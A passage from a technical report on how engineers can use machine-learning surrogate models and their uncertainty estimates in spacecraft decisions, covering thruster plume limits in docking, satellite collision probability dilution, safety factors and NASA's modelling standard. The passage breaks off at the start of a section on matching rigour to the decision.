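A gentler manoeuvre may be cheaper than both. If the standard deviation stays at 0.084 N, the predicted force has to fall 18 percent, to below about 0.205 N. If the errors shrink in proportion to the force, 0.225 N is low enough. Under the inverse-square rule, the team could achieve this by braking 4.3 to 4.5 metres from the array instead of 4.0 metres, or it could brake with less thrust for longer. A shorter pulse at full thrust would not help, because the limit is on the force, not the total push.

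All of this assumes that the surrogate's stated uncertainty of 0.05 N is accurate. If it were four times too small, the chance of exceeding the limit would be about 23 percent from surrogate error alone. An underestimate that large is realistic for an uncalibrated surrogate, since the dropout surrogate that Tangsali and colleagues trained on cars had errors 4.27 times as large as its raw standard deviations.

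### When the shape of the errors is unknown

The 2.33 comes from the normal distribution, and the team may have no evidence that its errors follow one. Cantelli's inequality, a general result in probability theory, gives a bound that holds for any shape. Let e be an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and let t and u be positive numbers. Whenever e is at least t, the ratio (e + u)²/(t + u)² is at least 1, so the probability can't be larger than the average of that ratio:

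P(e ≥ t) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(t + u)²

The bound is smallest when u = σ²/t. If t is k standard deviations, it becomes

P(e ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

For a probability of 1 percent, k must be √99, or 9.95. The table compares this value with those for milder assumptions. The double exponential has heavier tails than the normal. A single-peaked distribution has a probability density that rises to one peak and then falls.

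| Assumed shape of the errors | Multiplier for 1% | Highest acceptable prediction, σ = 0.05 N | Highest acceptable prediction, σ = 0.084 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 0.28 N | 0.20 N |
| Double exponential | 2.77 | 0.26 N | 0.17 N |
| Any single-peaked shape | 6.59 | 0.07 N | None |
| Any shape | 9.95 | None | None |

"None" means that the margin alone exceeds the limit of 0.40 N, so the rule would forbid even a firing with a predicted force of zero. If the team knows nothing about the shape, the rule therefore forbids every firing.

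For a limit three standard deviations away, Cantelli's bound is exact when the error has a 10 percent chance of being exactly 0.15 N and a 90 percent chance of being −0.017 N. Smooth physics will rarely produce exactly this distribution, but a plume whose dense core either hits or misses the array could produce something similar. A team that uses the smaller multiplier should at least check whether its held-out errors fall into two separate groups.

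With conformal calibration on held-out solver runs, the team does not have to assume a distribution for the surrogate's error. The team will rarely have enough measurements to do the same for the error between the solver and reality, so it will have to choose a distribution for that error largely by judgement.

Cantelli's inequality also requires the correct standard deviation and a mean error of zero. If the true standard deviation is four times the stated 0.05 N, a multiplier of 9.95 covers only 2.5 true standard deviations, and the bound rises from 1 percent to 14 percent.

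### Choosing which cases to send to the solver

When the team can recompute only some of its cases before a mission, it can start with those that have the largest reported uncertainties. This works only if cases with larger uncertainties tend to have larger errors. The standard deviations don't have to be the right size, so even a badly calibrated surrogate may be useful here.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. If dᵢ is the difference between case i's rank by uncertainty and its rank by absolute error, and there are n cases without ties,

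ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Here are five invented firings:

| Firing | Reported standard deviation | Actual error | Rank by uncertainty | Rank by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 N | 0.05 N | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.06 N | 0.12 N | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 N | 0.04 N | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.04 N | 0.02 N | 4 | 5 |
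| E | 0.03 N | 0.03 N | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 0.8. Despite this high correlation, a team that can run the solver only once would recompute A and leave B, which has by far the largest error. The root mean square error of the four firings not recomputed would be 0.066 N, slightly more than the 0.063 N for all five. Recomputing B instead would reduce it to 0.037 N.

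The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) measures this loss. The software removes cases in order of decreasing uncertainty and calculates the error of those that remain as a fraction of the original error. It then repeats this in order of decreasing true error, which is the best possible order. AUSE is the area between the two curves, or the average gap over all review fractions, so a perfect ranking scores zero. The five firings have an AUSE of about 0.12, most of which comes from the mistake at the top of the list.

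For cars, Tangsali and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.73 between uncertainty and error across points on the surface of the same car, depending on the method and the body style. The uncertainty is therefore a fair guide to where on a car the prediction is poor, and the largest uncertainties coincided with the main region of error around the rear edge of the roof. But because the correlations compare points on the same car, they don't show which cars to recompute.

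The study tested that separately, with one average pressure uncertainty per car:

| Method | Pressure AUSE, fastbacks | Pressure AUSE, notchbacks | Pressure AUSE, estates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (total) | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The Gaussian process has the best AUSE on the familiar cars and the worst on the estates, although many of the differences in score are within the sampling error. All the scores are close to zero, but this alone does not show that the methods order the cases well, because AUSE is also small when all the cases have similar errors and even a perfect order gains little. Tangsali and colleagues call the improvement from reviewing the most uncertain cars modest.

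The ranking was less reliable in the crash study. Over the whole car body, the correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.35 for dropout and 0.21 for the Gaussian process. For the epistemic part of the Gaussian process's uncertainty alone, it was −0.10, so using that part to choose points for review would have been slightly worse than choosing at random.

Ranking firings by uncertainty also ignores how likely a solver run is to change the decision. Suppose the force limit is 0.40 N. One firing has a predicted force of 0.05 N with a standard deviation of 0.08 N, and another has a predicted force of 0.27 N with a standard deviation of 0.05 N. The first prediction is more uncertain, but it is 4.4 standard deviations below the limit, so a solver run would hardly ever change the decision. The second is only 2.6 standard deviations below the limit, so the team should usually recompute it first.

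Engineers who estimate failure probabilities use the same idea. *CAMERA* (2022), a method for aerospace subsystems, fits a surrogate to a few simulation runs, then adds runs chosen to locate the boundary between safe and failed designs more precisely. It can also combine fast, coarse simulations with slower, more accurate ones. It builds on a result by Li and Xiu, who combined surrogate predictions with solver runs and showed that the estimated failure probability approaches the true one if the surrogate's accuracy is known. For instance, if the surrogate error in the docking example could never exceed 0.10 N, the team would need solver runs only for predictions between 0.30 N and 0.50 N, because outside that range the surrogate and the solver would have to be on the same side of the limit. A strict bound on the error is harder to obtain than an average error.

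Both rankings can still miss a wrong prediction that has a small standard deviation, so the team should use part of its solver time on random cases from the rest of the list. If the solver finds no force above the limit in 59 randomly chosen cases, the team can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the remaining cases exceed it, regardless of the surrogate's output.

### Surrogates that err on the safe side

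A team can make the surrogate predict too high on purpose, or compare its prediction with a stricter limit, instead of adding a margin to an accurate prediction. Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues suggest the stricter limit for aircraft fuel tanks in *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, a collaboration between Ghent University and Boeing. Airliners pump nitrogen-enriched air into their tanks to make an explosion less likely. To certify the system, a manufacturer has to simulate more than 10,000 flights and work out how often the tanks would be flammable.

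The surrogate predicts ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels for every minute of a flight. A minute counts as flammable if at least one temperature is within a dangerous range and at least one oxygen level is above a threshold. Widening the temperature range and lowering the oxygen threshold would catch more of the truly flammable minutes but also cause more false alarms. Heidari and colleagues propose this as a simple way to adjust the balance between missed flammable minutes and false alarms, but report no results for it.

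In their results with the original thresholds, an ensemble found 98.6 percent of the flammable minutes, and 97.5 percent of the minutes it flagged were truly flammable. Its overall accuracy was 99.97 percent, but together these figures imply that only about 0.7 percent of all minutes were flammable, so a model that never raised an alarm would have been more than 99 percent accurate. The misses and false alarms nearly cancel in the total number of flagged minutes, which is about 1 percent too high. That would be an excellent result for an average over a whole fleet, but it doesn't help a docking team, because a false alarm on one firing doesn't repair the array damaged by a dangerous firing that the model missed.

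Quantile regression, which Heidari and colleagues also tested, puts the bias into the training. For a chosen level τ, the loss for a solver value y and a prediction ŷ is

L = max[τ(y − ŷ), (τ − 1)(y − ŷ)]

With τ = 0.975, a prediction that is 0.1 N too low is penalized 39 times as heavily as one that is 0.1 N too high. Training therefore pushes the prediction up until only about 2.5 percent of the solver's values lie above it. To meet a 1 percent ceiling on that share, the team would set τ to 0.99. If it had 200 solver runs, only about two should then lie above the predicted bound, which is very little data to fit it with.

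In the fuel-tank study, quantile regression needed less computation than the ensemble but gave wider intervals. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were the most reliable of the three methods, though occasionally overconfident, and dropout's coverage was inconsistent. The ensemble's accuracy stopped improving after a few networks, but its coverage kept rising until it had about 23 networks, so a team that chooses ensemble size by accuracy alone may stop adding networks too early.

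Known physical properties can give firmer bounds. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024), a review of methods that deliberately overestimate failure probabilities, discusses two such properties, which are that an output always rises or falls with an input and that there is a limit on how quickly it can change. If the force always falls with distance, a solver result of 0.28 N at 3.8 metres is an upper limit on the force the solver would give at 4 metres, and no surrogate is needed. But this assumption needs checking, because a plume spreads as it travels, and moving away can bring more of the array into it and increase the total force.

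This kind of caution can overstate the risk slightly or greatly. Among the toy problems in the review, a biased surrogate gave 5.2 percent for a failure probability of 5 percent. A method that relied only on the output being monotonic (always rising or always falling) gave 1.2 percent for a probability of 0.1 percent. An operator with a 1 percent limit would reject a firing based on that second estimate, even though its true failure probability is a tenth of the limit.

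### Safety factors and the claim of lighter margins

Flexcompute expects its plume model to permit lighter structural margins. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Crater Formation for Gas-Granular Flows*, slides from a NASA-funded project on landing plumes, Fontenot (2023) states that modelling uncertainty often makes landing systems overly conservative, which raises their cost and reduces their performance. But the uncertainty he describes comes from physical models of limited fidelity and a shortage of good experiments. A surrogate trained on such a model would reproduce its errors, and the surrogate's uncertainty estimate would not include them. For landers, at least, a better estimate of surrogate error would therefore not remove the main reason for the large margins.

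In the docking example, with normal errors and a 1 percent ceiling, the margin is 2.33 × 0.084, or about 0.195 N. A surrogate with no error would reduce it by 20 percent, to 0.156 N. Reducing it further would require improving the solver or the inputs.

A structure also has safety factors, which engineers could mistake for protection against a wrong plume prediction. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines a factor of safety as a number that multiplies the limit load, the largest load a structure is expected to meet in service. This limit load is a prediction, unlike the operator's limit of 0.40 N. Metal structures must withstand at least 1.4 times the limit load without breaking. The factor rises to 2.0 for joints and other discontinuities in safety-critical composite parts, and 3.0 for glass.

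The factor of 1.4 doesn't cover errors in the load itself. NASA requires limit loads to be "well defined" before engineers apply the factors, and its standard covers neither load calculation nor load uncertainty factors. The structural criteria are deterministic, and a project needs case-by-case approval to supplement or replace them with probabilistic ones, so a supplier can't drop the 1.4 on its own just because its surrogate reports a standard deviation.

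The European standard explains more about what the factors are for. In ECSS's *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware* (2019), they cover the chosen probability of the load level and the assumed uncertainty in material properties and manufacturing. Errors in mathematical models have a separate model factor, typically 1.2 at the start of a new satellite project. Engineers can reduce it step by step to 1.0 as they show that the model agrees with tests. For a satellite, the design load is

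design limit load = limit load × model factor × project factor × qualification factor

where the project factor allows for changes in an immature design and the qualification factor sets the test load. Engineers then multiply the result by the factor of safety.

NASA's *Load Analyses of Spacecraft and Payloads* (2026) makes a similar separation, and its latest revision adds that uncertainty factors should not replace factors of safety. According to Vibrationdata's *NASA-STD-5002B*, a summary of the revision, the uncertainty factors cover errors in the models and in the applied forces, and engineers may reduce the factors with approval as test evidence accumulates. A good surrogate could legitimately make a structure lighter through such a reduction, provided that the support comes from tests and not only from the surrogate's own standard deviation.

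The table applies this to an invented hinge that must withstand a predicted plume force of 0.25 N. The original design doubles the prediction to allow for a crude plume model. For simplicity, the later rows use a load that the force has a 1 percent chance of exceeding, and leave out the project and qualification factors.

| How the engineers treat the uncertainty | Load for design | Factor of safety | Required strength |
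|---|---|---|---|
| Crude model, prediction doubled | 0.50 N | 1.4 | 0.70 N |
| Full error budget | 0.44 N | 1.4 | 0.62 N |
| Surrogate's reported uncertainty only | 0.37 N | 1.4 | 0.51 N |
| Reported uncertainty only, no factor of safety | 0.37 N | None | 0.37 N |
| Full error budget and a model factor of 1.2 | 0.53 N | 1.4 | 0.75 N |

The full error budget makes the hinge about 11 percent lighter, if its mass is proportional to its strength. The savings in the next two rows are larger because one leaves out the solver's errors and the other also leaves out the allowance for weak material and poor manufacture, which no plume surrogate models.

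The last row shows the opposite mistake. If the model factor of 1.2 covers errors already in the budget, the engineers have counted them twice, and the hinge ends up heavier than with the crude model. This is easy to do with a conservative surrogate, because its prediction already includes a margin that a later team may not know about. ECSS prevents one form of double counting by applying the qualification factor to satellites only at system level, so that it isn't multiplied in again for every part. A team can also avoid double counting by listing each error, the allowance that covers it and who applied that allowance.

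The same question arises about the operator's limit of 0.40 N. Suppose the array would break at 0.56 N, and the operator divided that by 1.4 to get the limit. The margin between the two values is there in case the hinge is weaker than its design value. With the full error budget, the chance of exceeding 0.56 N is only about 0.01 percent, so the visiting team might argue that the firing is safe. But that argument uses the margin to cover plume errors, which leaves no margin for a weak hinge.

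Teams can revise a margin as they learn more. *Safety-margin-based design and redesign considering mixed epistemic model uncertainty* (2019) describes a process in which engineers set a margin with a rough model, learn more from a test or a detailed simulation, and then redesign if necessary. The strategy with the best expected performance included redesigning parts that turned out to be too heavy as well as those that turned out to be unsafe. A docking team could similarly start with a large margin and reduce it after measured firings, which is much cheaper than rebuilding a hinge.

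### The order of options and the real-time default

When the team has time before the flight, it can go through the options roughly in order of cost:

1. Accept the firing if the full error budget, including the solver's errors, meets the operator's rule.
2. Change the manoeuvre if it doesn't. Braking earlier, using less thrust or choosing another thruster may lower the force enough, and the team then repeats the calculation for the new firing.
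3. Run the solver if surrogate error is a large part of the total and a plausible result would change the decision.
4. Test if most of the uncertainty lies between the solver and reality, where further solver runs can't reduce it.
5. Hold if none of these brings the risk down to an acceptable level, or if they would cost more than giving up the manoeuvre.

In the docking example, the planned firing carries a 3.7 percent risk, which the team can't accept. Braking 4.5 metres from the array lowers the risk to about 0.8 percent without a solver run or a test. The team should brake slightly farther away than that, because the calculation assumes normally distributed errors.

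Whether to run a test or change the manoeuvre also depends on how many similar dockings the team plans. If there will be hundreds, a test may be more useful than changing each manoeuvre, since it reduces the uncertainty in all of them. A test may not be worth running for a single docking.

During the approach, the software can't run the solver or a test. It can only accept the firing, switch to another manoeuvre that the team has already approved, or hold. The team should calculate in advance the highest acceptable prediction for each distance and angle, with the solver's errors and the multiplier already included. The software then compares the surrogate's prediction with that limit. If the reported standard deviation is larger than the team assumed, the software lowers the limit accordingly.

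The software should default to holding whenever the prediction fails the rule, an input is outside the trained range, the standard deviation is missing or zero, or the surrogate doesn't return a prediction in time. The hold has to be a specific manoeuvre, such as backing away with thrusters whose plumes miss the client, and the team has to check it with the solver before the flight. It can't depend on a new prediction from the surrogate that has just failed a check.

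Holding is no longer an option once the spacecraft is so close and moving so fast that it may hit the client unless it fires the thruster with the harmful plume. The team should calculate the distance at which this happens for each approach speed and have the software make the decision before the spacecraft reaches it. Past that distance, the software should compare the expected losses of the remaining actions, because damaging a solar array may be better than a collision.

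## When a larger uncertainty lowers the computed risk

In the docking example, counting more errors raised the computed risk and made the spacecraft hold. But when operators check whether two satellites will collide, increasing the uncertainty in their predicted positions beyond a certain point lowers the computed probability of a collision. Analysts call this effect probability dilution. An engineer who widens the uncertainty to be safe may therefore cancel a manoeuvre that the original figures called for.

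### The collision formula

A predicted close pass between two objects in orbit is called a conjunction. Analysts estimate both positions at the moment of closest approach and work in the encounter plane, which is perpendicular to the relative velocity. The objects collide if the distance between their centres in that plane is less than R, their combined radius. Let d be the predicted miss distance, and suppose the error in relative position is normal, with the same standard deviation σ in both directions. If R is small enough, the probability density hardly changes across a disc of radius R. The collision probability is then the density at distance d multiplied by the area of the disc:

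P ≈ πR² × (1/2πσ²) exp(−d²/2σ²) = (R²/2σ²) exp(−d²/2σ²)

Increasing σ raises the exponential, because the miss distance d becomes smaller relative to the possible error. It also lowers R²/2σ², because the same total probability spreads over a larger area while the disc stays the same size. The two effects balance at σ = d/√2, where P reaches its maximum of about 0.37R²/d².

In the August edition of its conjunction handbook, NASA (2026) recommends acting to prevent a collision when its probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. The table applies that threshold to two objects with a combined radius of 20 metres and a predicted miss distance of 1,000 metres.

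| Position uncertainty σ | Collision probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 2 in 100 million | No manoeuvre |
| 707 m | 1.5 in 10,000 | Manoeuvre |
| 1,414 m | 0.8 in 10,000 | No manoeuvre |
| 5,000 m | 8 in a million | No manoeuvre |

The operator would act only if σ were between about 480 and 1,180 metres. If σ is 200 metres, the predicted miss is five standard deviations, so the tracking data are good evidence that the objects will miss. If σ is 5,000 metres, the objects' positions are barely known, and the probability is low only because two small objects rarely meet in a large area. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) compares these cases to two cars in a large car park. If someone has seen the cars at opposite ends, they are not side by side. They are probably not side by side if nobody knows where they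 are, either, but a quick look could show that they are.

Real position errors are usually larger in one direction than in the other. If the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, the factor in front of the exponential becomes R²/2σ₁σ₂. When the predicted miss is along the direction of σ₁, the probability rises with σ₁ until σ₁ = d, then falls more slowly than in the table. When the miss is along the direction of σ₂, any increase in σ₁ lowers the probability.

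### Learned models of atmospheric density

AI surrogates enter this calculation through the thin air that slows satellites in low orbits. According to Licata and Mehta (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification Techniques for Space Weather Modeling*, drag is the largest single source of uncertainty in predicting satellite positions there. The drag acceleration is

a = ½ρ(c_D A/m)v²

where ρ is the air density, c_D the drag coefficient, A the satellite's cross-section, m its mass and v its speed relative to the air. An error in density changes the drag by the same percentage. If the resulting error in acceleration, δa, stays constant, it moves the satellite along its orbit by about (3/2)δa·t² in a time t. For an illustrative drag of 5 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², a 10 percent density error gives a position error of 560 metres after one day and 2.2 kilometres after two. About 70 percent of that appears in the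 encounter plane if the orbits cross at right angles, and almost none in a head-on pass.

Licata and Mehta trained one pair of networks to reproduce HASDM, the US Space Force's density model, which uses observed satellite drag to correct an older empirical model. The data were 58,440 global density maps from 2000 to 2020, each compressed from 12,312 values to a few coefficients. One network estimated uncertainty with dropout, and the other predicted a standard deviation directly. Both were trained with a loss that penalises a wrong standard deviation as well as a wrong mean. For the dropout network, they passed each training input through the network many times and calculated the loss from the mean and spread of the outputs. Earlier work with ordinary squared error had produced uncertainties that were too small.

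On test data, the average density error was about 11 percent for both networks. Licata and Mehta then compared the actual coverage of 20 intervals, from 5 to 99 percent, with the stated coverage. The average difference was 1.8 percentage points for dropout and 2.8 for direct prediction. But at 200 kilometres, where satellites meet the densest air, the 90 percent intervals were too narrow, and their coverage was 10 to 15 percent too low. At 700 and 800 kilometres, the intervals were too wide.

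These uncertainties cover the networks' differences from HASDM, which serves as the solver here, but not HASDM's own errors. A second pair of networks was trained on densities derived from accelerometer data from the CHAMP satellite. Their test errors were about 13 percent, and their coverage was within 2 percentage points of the target for every interval. CHAMP flew at about 460 kilometres when the sun was active and had descended to about 300 by the time the sun was quiet. The direct-prediction network gave its smallest uncertainties at the altitudes where CHAMP had flown under similar solar conditions, and larger ones elsewhere. Larger uncertainties are sensible for unfamiliar inputs, but CHAMP took no measurements at those combinations of altitude and solar conditions to check whether the increase was large enough.

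*A Machine-Learning-Based Global Thermospheric Density Forecasting Model* (Wang and Bai, 2026) presents AETHER-P³, a network that predicts density up to six hours ahead from the last three hours of solar and geomagnetic data and the estimates of two older density models. Wang and Bai trained it on accelerometer data from four satellites and used evidential regression to estimate its uncertainty. For periods kept out of training, the correlation between predicted and measured density was above 0.95 in quiet conditions and 0.89 to 0.90 in an extreme storm. Wang and Bai report that the uncertainty stayed well calibrated throughout, but the evidence for extreme conditions comes from a single storm, in May 2024. They give a validated altitude range of roughly 300 to 520 kilometres, which excludes the altitude where Licata and Mehta's networks were overconfident.

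A six-hour forecast is also short for collision avoidance, since operators typically decide about two days before the closest approach. A standard deviation for each time and place is not enough to calculate the position error because, as with repeated firings, the total error also depends on how long each individual error lasts. *AETHER-P3 Nowcast v1.0* (Wang and Bai, 2026) describes a version for current conditions that also reports aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Evidential training does not separate the two reliably, so operators should rely on the total uncertainty instead.

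Suppose density errors cause nearly all of the 707-metre uncertainty in the table. An engineer who distrusts the surrogate and doubles its standard deviation would raise σ to 1,414 metres and cancel the manoeuvre. A standard deviation 3.5 times too small would reduce σ to about 200 metres and lead to the same decision, so overestimating the uncertainty is no safer here than underestimating it.

### The false confidence theorem

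Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that dilution is a symptom of using probability to describe ignorance about something fixed. Two objects with set orbits will either collide or miss, and the randomness is in the tracking data. Their theorem has three premises:

1. The true value θ, here the relative position at closest approach, is fixed, while the tracking data would vary if someone collected them again.
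2. For almost every possible data set x, the analyst's method gives a continuous probability density f_x for θ, and this density has a finite maximum.
3. The analyst's degrees of belief add up like probabilities, so any belief not assigned to "collision" goes to "no collision".

Let B be a small region around the true value θ. By the second premise, the belief in B is at most the maximum density multiplied by the size of B. The maximum may vary with the data, but for any p below 1, there is a value η that it stays below with probability at least p. If the size of B is α/η, the belief in B is at most α with at least that probability. By the third premise, the statement "θ is outside B" then receives a belief of at least 1 − α, although it is false because B contains θ. So for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a false statement to which the method assigns a belief of at least 1 − α with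 probability at least p.

In the collision example, B is the disc of radius R = 20 metres. The maximum density is 1/(2πσ²) whatever the data, so the belief in a collision cannot exceed R²/(2σ²), which is 8 in a million when σ = 5,000 metres. An analyst would then be at least 99.9992 percent confident of a miss even if the objects were on course to collide.

The theorem applies to every ordinary continuous distribution, including a perfectly calibrated one, because B can be made as small as necessary for the proof. Often the false statement has no practical importance. For example, it would not harm a docking team to be wrongly confident that the force on the array is not within a millionth of a newton of 0.3127 N. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the affected statements matter. They do matter for satellites, because "no collision" is one of them.

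The practical result is a rate of missed collisions. Suppose the objects really are heading for a direct hit. The predicted miss distance then exceeds d with probability exp(−d²/2σ²), and an operator with threshold T fails to act when the formula for P gives less than T. Combining the two gives

probability of missing a head-on collision = 2Tσ²/R²

up to a maximum of 1. Balch and colleagues examined a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, then in use at NASA, and found that an operator would miss 9 percent of such collisions when σ is 10 times R, 35 percent at 20 times, and all of them above about 34 times. With today's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a radius of 20 metres, the operator misses 2 percent at σ = 200 metres, 25 percent at 707 metres and all of them from 1,414 metres. NASA's handbook also advises acting when the predicted miss is smaller than the combined radius, but at σ = 5,000 metres that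 would catch only 8 in a million.

A larger spread reduces the actual risk when it comes from the satellite's physical motion. Balch and colleagues give the example of a tumbling satellite that has a badly controlled thruster and is certain to be hit if it stays on course. A strong push in a random direction will probably save it, but recalculating its orbit with worse data won't change its path.

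### The operators' reply

Hejduk and colleagues, who worked for NASA's conjunction programme, agree that a diluted low probability is not evidence of safety, and their decision table lists that case as "No Conclusion". But they deny that it obliges anyone to manoeuvre. During a manoeuvre a thruster may stick, and science observations stop until the satellite is back in its orbit, so their default is not to manoeuvre unless the evidence justifies it. In statistical terms, their null hypothesis is that the objects will miss. An earlier study started from the opposite hypothesis, that the objects will collide, and required data to rule it out.

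Hejduk and colleagues also point to untracked debris. In 2019 there were about 500,000 pieces at least a centimetre across, but only about 22,000 objects were catalogued, so operators could not predict about 95 percent of potential collisions. A new radar was about to add many small, poorly tracked objects to the catalogue. The researchers found it odd that operators should have to manoeuvre to avoid these objects after accepting the same risk while the objects were untracked.

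The debris argument is weak, because an operator can't avoid an untracked fragment but may be able to avoid a tracked one with little effort. The argument that avoidance would take too many manoeuvres is stronger. At σ = 5,000 metres and a predicted miss of 1,000 metres, about 8 encounters in a million end in a collision, if the computed probability matches the long-run frequency. Preventing one collision would then take roughly 130,000 manoeuvres, compared with at most 10,000 at NASA's threshold.

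Even people close to NASA's programme disagree about whether adding up computed collision probabilities gives the expected frequency of collisions. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that it may not, because the calculation rests on a hidden assumption. Placing a normal distribution for the true position around the estimate is equivalent to assuming that, before tracking, every relative position was equally likely. This may be reasonable for stray debris across a few kilometres, but it is doubtful for two satellites whose operators keep them apart.

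Balch and colleagues count how many real collision courses go undetected, while the operators count how many manoeuvres it takes to prevent one collision. With poor tracking, a rule can miss every collision course and still be a defensible way to use fuel, because collision courses are so rare. But the operator can't treat the low probability as a finding that this particular pass is safe.

### Comparing the remedies

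Alfano's maximum-probability method removes the dilution. If σ is larger than the value at which P peaks, the analyst reduces it to that value, keeping the predicted miss distance and the shape of the distribution unchanged. Hejduk and colleagues show two diluted cases from NASA's records. In one, the probability rose from 6 in a billion to 5 in a million, still well below the threshold. In the other, it rose from 7 in 10 million to 5 in 10,000, which would justify a manoeuvre. They object to the method because new tracking data normally change the miss distance too, so the result may not be a true maximum.

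The method prevents extra uncertainty from lowering the computed risk, but it leaves most of the false confidence in place, which is a more serious weakness. For a radius of 20 metres, the formula gives a maximum above 1 in 10,000 only if the predicted miss is below about 1,200 metres. At σ = 5,000 metres, only 3 percent of real head-on collisions would produce a prediction that close, so the operator would still miss the other 97 percent.

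Balch and colleagues instead recommend a test based on confidence regions. The operator uses tracking data to compute a region that would contain the true position in, say, 95 percent of repeated data sets, and manoeuvres if a collision is possible anywhere inside it. In the encounter plane, the 95 percent region is a circle with a radius of 2.45σ around the predicted position. More uncertainty enlarges the circle, so it can never cancel a manoeuvre. In their full version, each satellite has an ellipsoid extending four standard deviations, and the operator manoeuvres when the two overlap. This caps the collision rate at 0.227 percent. The cap is well above 1 in 10,000, but it would hold even if every conjunction were a real collision course.

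A different approach keeps ignorance about σ separate from random error. Suppose the team trusts σ only to within a factor of two. If the stated value is 707 metres, the true σ could be anywhere from 354 to 1,414 metres, and the team calculates the highest and lowest P in that range. It does nothing if the highest P is below the threshold, manoeuvres if the lowest is above it, and otherwise looks for better data. In the table below, the team manoeuvres if the data don't arrive in time. The manoeuvre counts come from Hejduk and colleagues, who applied three of the rules to diluted conjunctions of twelve NASA spacecraft, two days before closest approach.

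| Rule | σ = 200 m | σ = 707 m | σ = 5,000 m | Head-on collisions missed at 5,000 m | Manoeuvres in NASA's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed probability | No | Yes | No | 100% | 48 |
| Maximum probability | No | Yes | Yes | 97% | 95 |
| 95% confidence region | No | Yes | Yes | 5% | 364 |
| σ known within a factor of two | No | Yes | No | 100% | Not counted |

Allowing σ to vary corrects for a badly calibrated surrogate but still treats position as random for each value of σ. If σ really is thousands of metres, false confidence returns. The confidence region avoids this by dropping the third premise of the theorem. If the region includes a possible collision, the analyst assigns no belief to either outcome, and both remain plausible. This approach requires more than seven times as many manoeuvres in the diluted cases, and the manoeuvres are large. At σ = 5,000 metres, the satellite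 would have to move until the predicted miss distance was over 12 kilometres. Hejduk and colleagues found that the number of manoeuvres hardly changed between confidence levels of 90 and 99 percent. Their counts do not measure how many collisions any of the rules would have prevented.

Practice has changed little. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) reports that NASA, the French and Japanese space agencies and the European Union's tracking service all compare the computed probability with a threshold, with minor variations. Hejduk and Snow complain that many proposed replacements don't go beyond theory. Hejduk has also worked on an alternative, presented in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025), which draws conclusions about the miss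 distance itself, treated as a fixed unknown. NASA's 2026 handbook keeps the threshold but lets operators choose more conservative methods, including Alfano's and Balch's. A commercial service described in Satcat's *Pc Dilution* flags diluted conjunctions and shows the maximum probability beside the ordinary one, so operators can at least tell when a low probability results from large uncertainty.

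Better tracking is often the most useful remedy, because it reduces σ. In NASA's data, the number of diluted conjunctions above the ordinary threshold fell from 59 three days ahead to 33 one day ahead. If operators wait for better tracking, though, any manoeuvre usually has to be larger. NASA's handbook recommends that operators supply realistic position uncertainties with their predicted orbits and check whether the data are good enough to act on. An object usually fails that check if analysts have projected its orbit too far beyond its last tracking data.

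### Why the docking limit behaves differently

Dilution happens because the positions that cause a collision form a small, bounded region. In the docking example, by contrast, every force above 0.40 N breaks the rule, so a wider distribution can't spread past the dangerous values. With normal errors and a prediction of 0.25 N, the chance of exceeding the limit keeps rising with the standard deviation, from 0.13 percent at 0.05 N to 44 percent at 1 N. For errors of any shape, if only their scale changes and the prediction is below the limit, widening the uncertainty never lowers the computed risk, so it can only make the spacecraft's decisions more cautious.

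If the prediction is above the limit, widening a symmetric distribution around it lowers the computed risk, but only towards 50 percent. The risk therefore stays above the operator's 1 percent ceiling.

Dilution can return if the docking team instead computes the chance that the centre of the plume's dense core will hit a small component of the client. Suppose the component is a camera lens 2 centimetres wide, and the core should pass 30 centimetres to one side of it. In one dimension, the chance of a hit is about 0.09 percent if the aim is uncertain by 10 centimetres, 1.6 percent at 30 centimetres and 0.9 percent at 80 centimetres. Under a 1 percent ceiling, the software would allow the firing at 10 centimetres, forbid it at 30 and allow it again at 80. To prevent this, the team can require a 99 percent interval for the core's position to stay clear of the lens, which is the confidence-region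 test in one dimension.

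## The evidence needed before flight use

Before a surrogate can influence a thruster firing, an engineer has to approve it for that use. The team must plan early for the evidence this approval requires, because some of it takes months of solver runs and some takes measurements. NASA's existing standard for models that support critical decisions covers much of what the engineer should require.

### The standard that followed Columbia

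NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B) originated in the Columbia accident, when engineers used the Crater formula far outside its test data. NASA developed the standard in response to a 2004 report on what the whole agency should learn from the accident investigation. NASA issued an interim version in 2006 and the first full version in 2008. The current revision, approved in March 2024, contains 43 requirements that specify what engineers must do, record and report for any kind of model, and leave the methods to each discipline.

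The standard's requirements are binding only where a programme, project or contract cites them. NASA highly recommends them for critical decisions, and a project can adapt them if the official with delegated technical authority approves. A private servicing company working for a private client need not follow the standard unless its contract requires it.

The companion handbook, NASA-HDBK-7009B (NASA, 2026), was approved in February 2026. It gives guidance on meeting the requirements but adds no new ones.

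### Matching the rigour to the decision

The standard ties rigour to two things, the consequence of a wrong decision and the influence of the model on that decision. Each has five levels, and the example matrix in the standard combines them:

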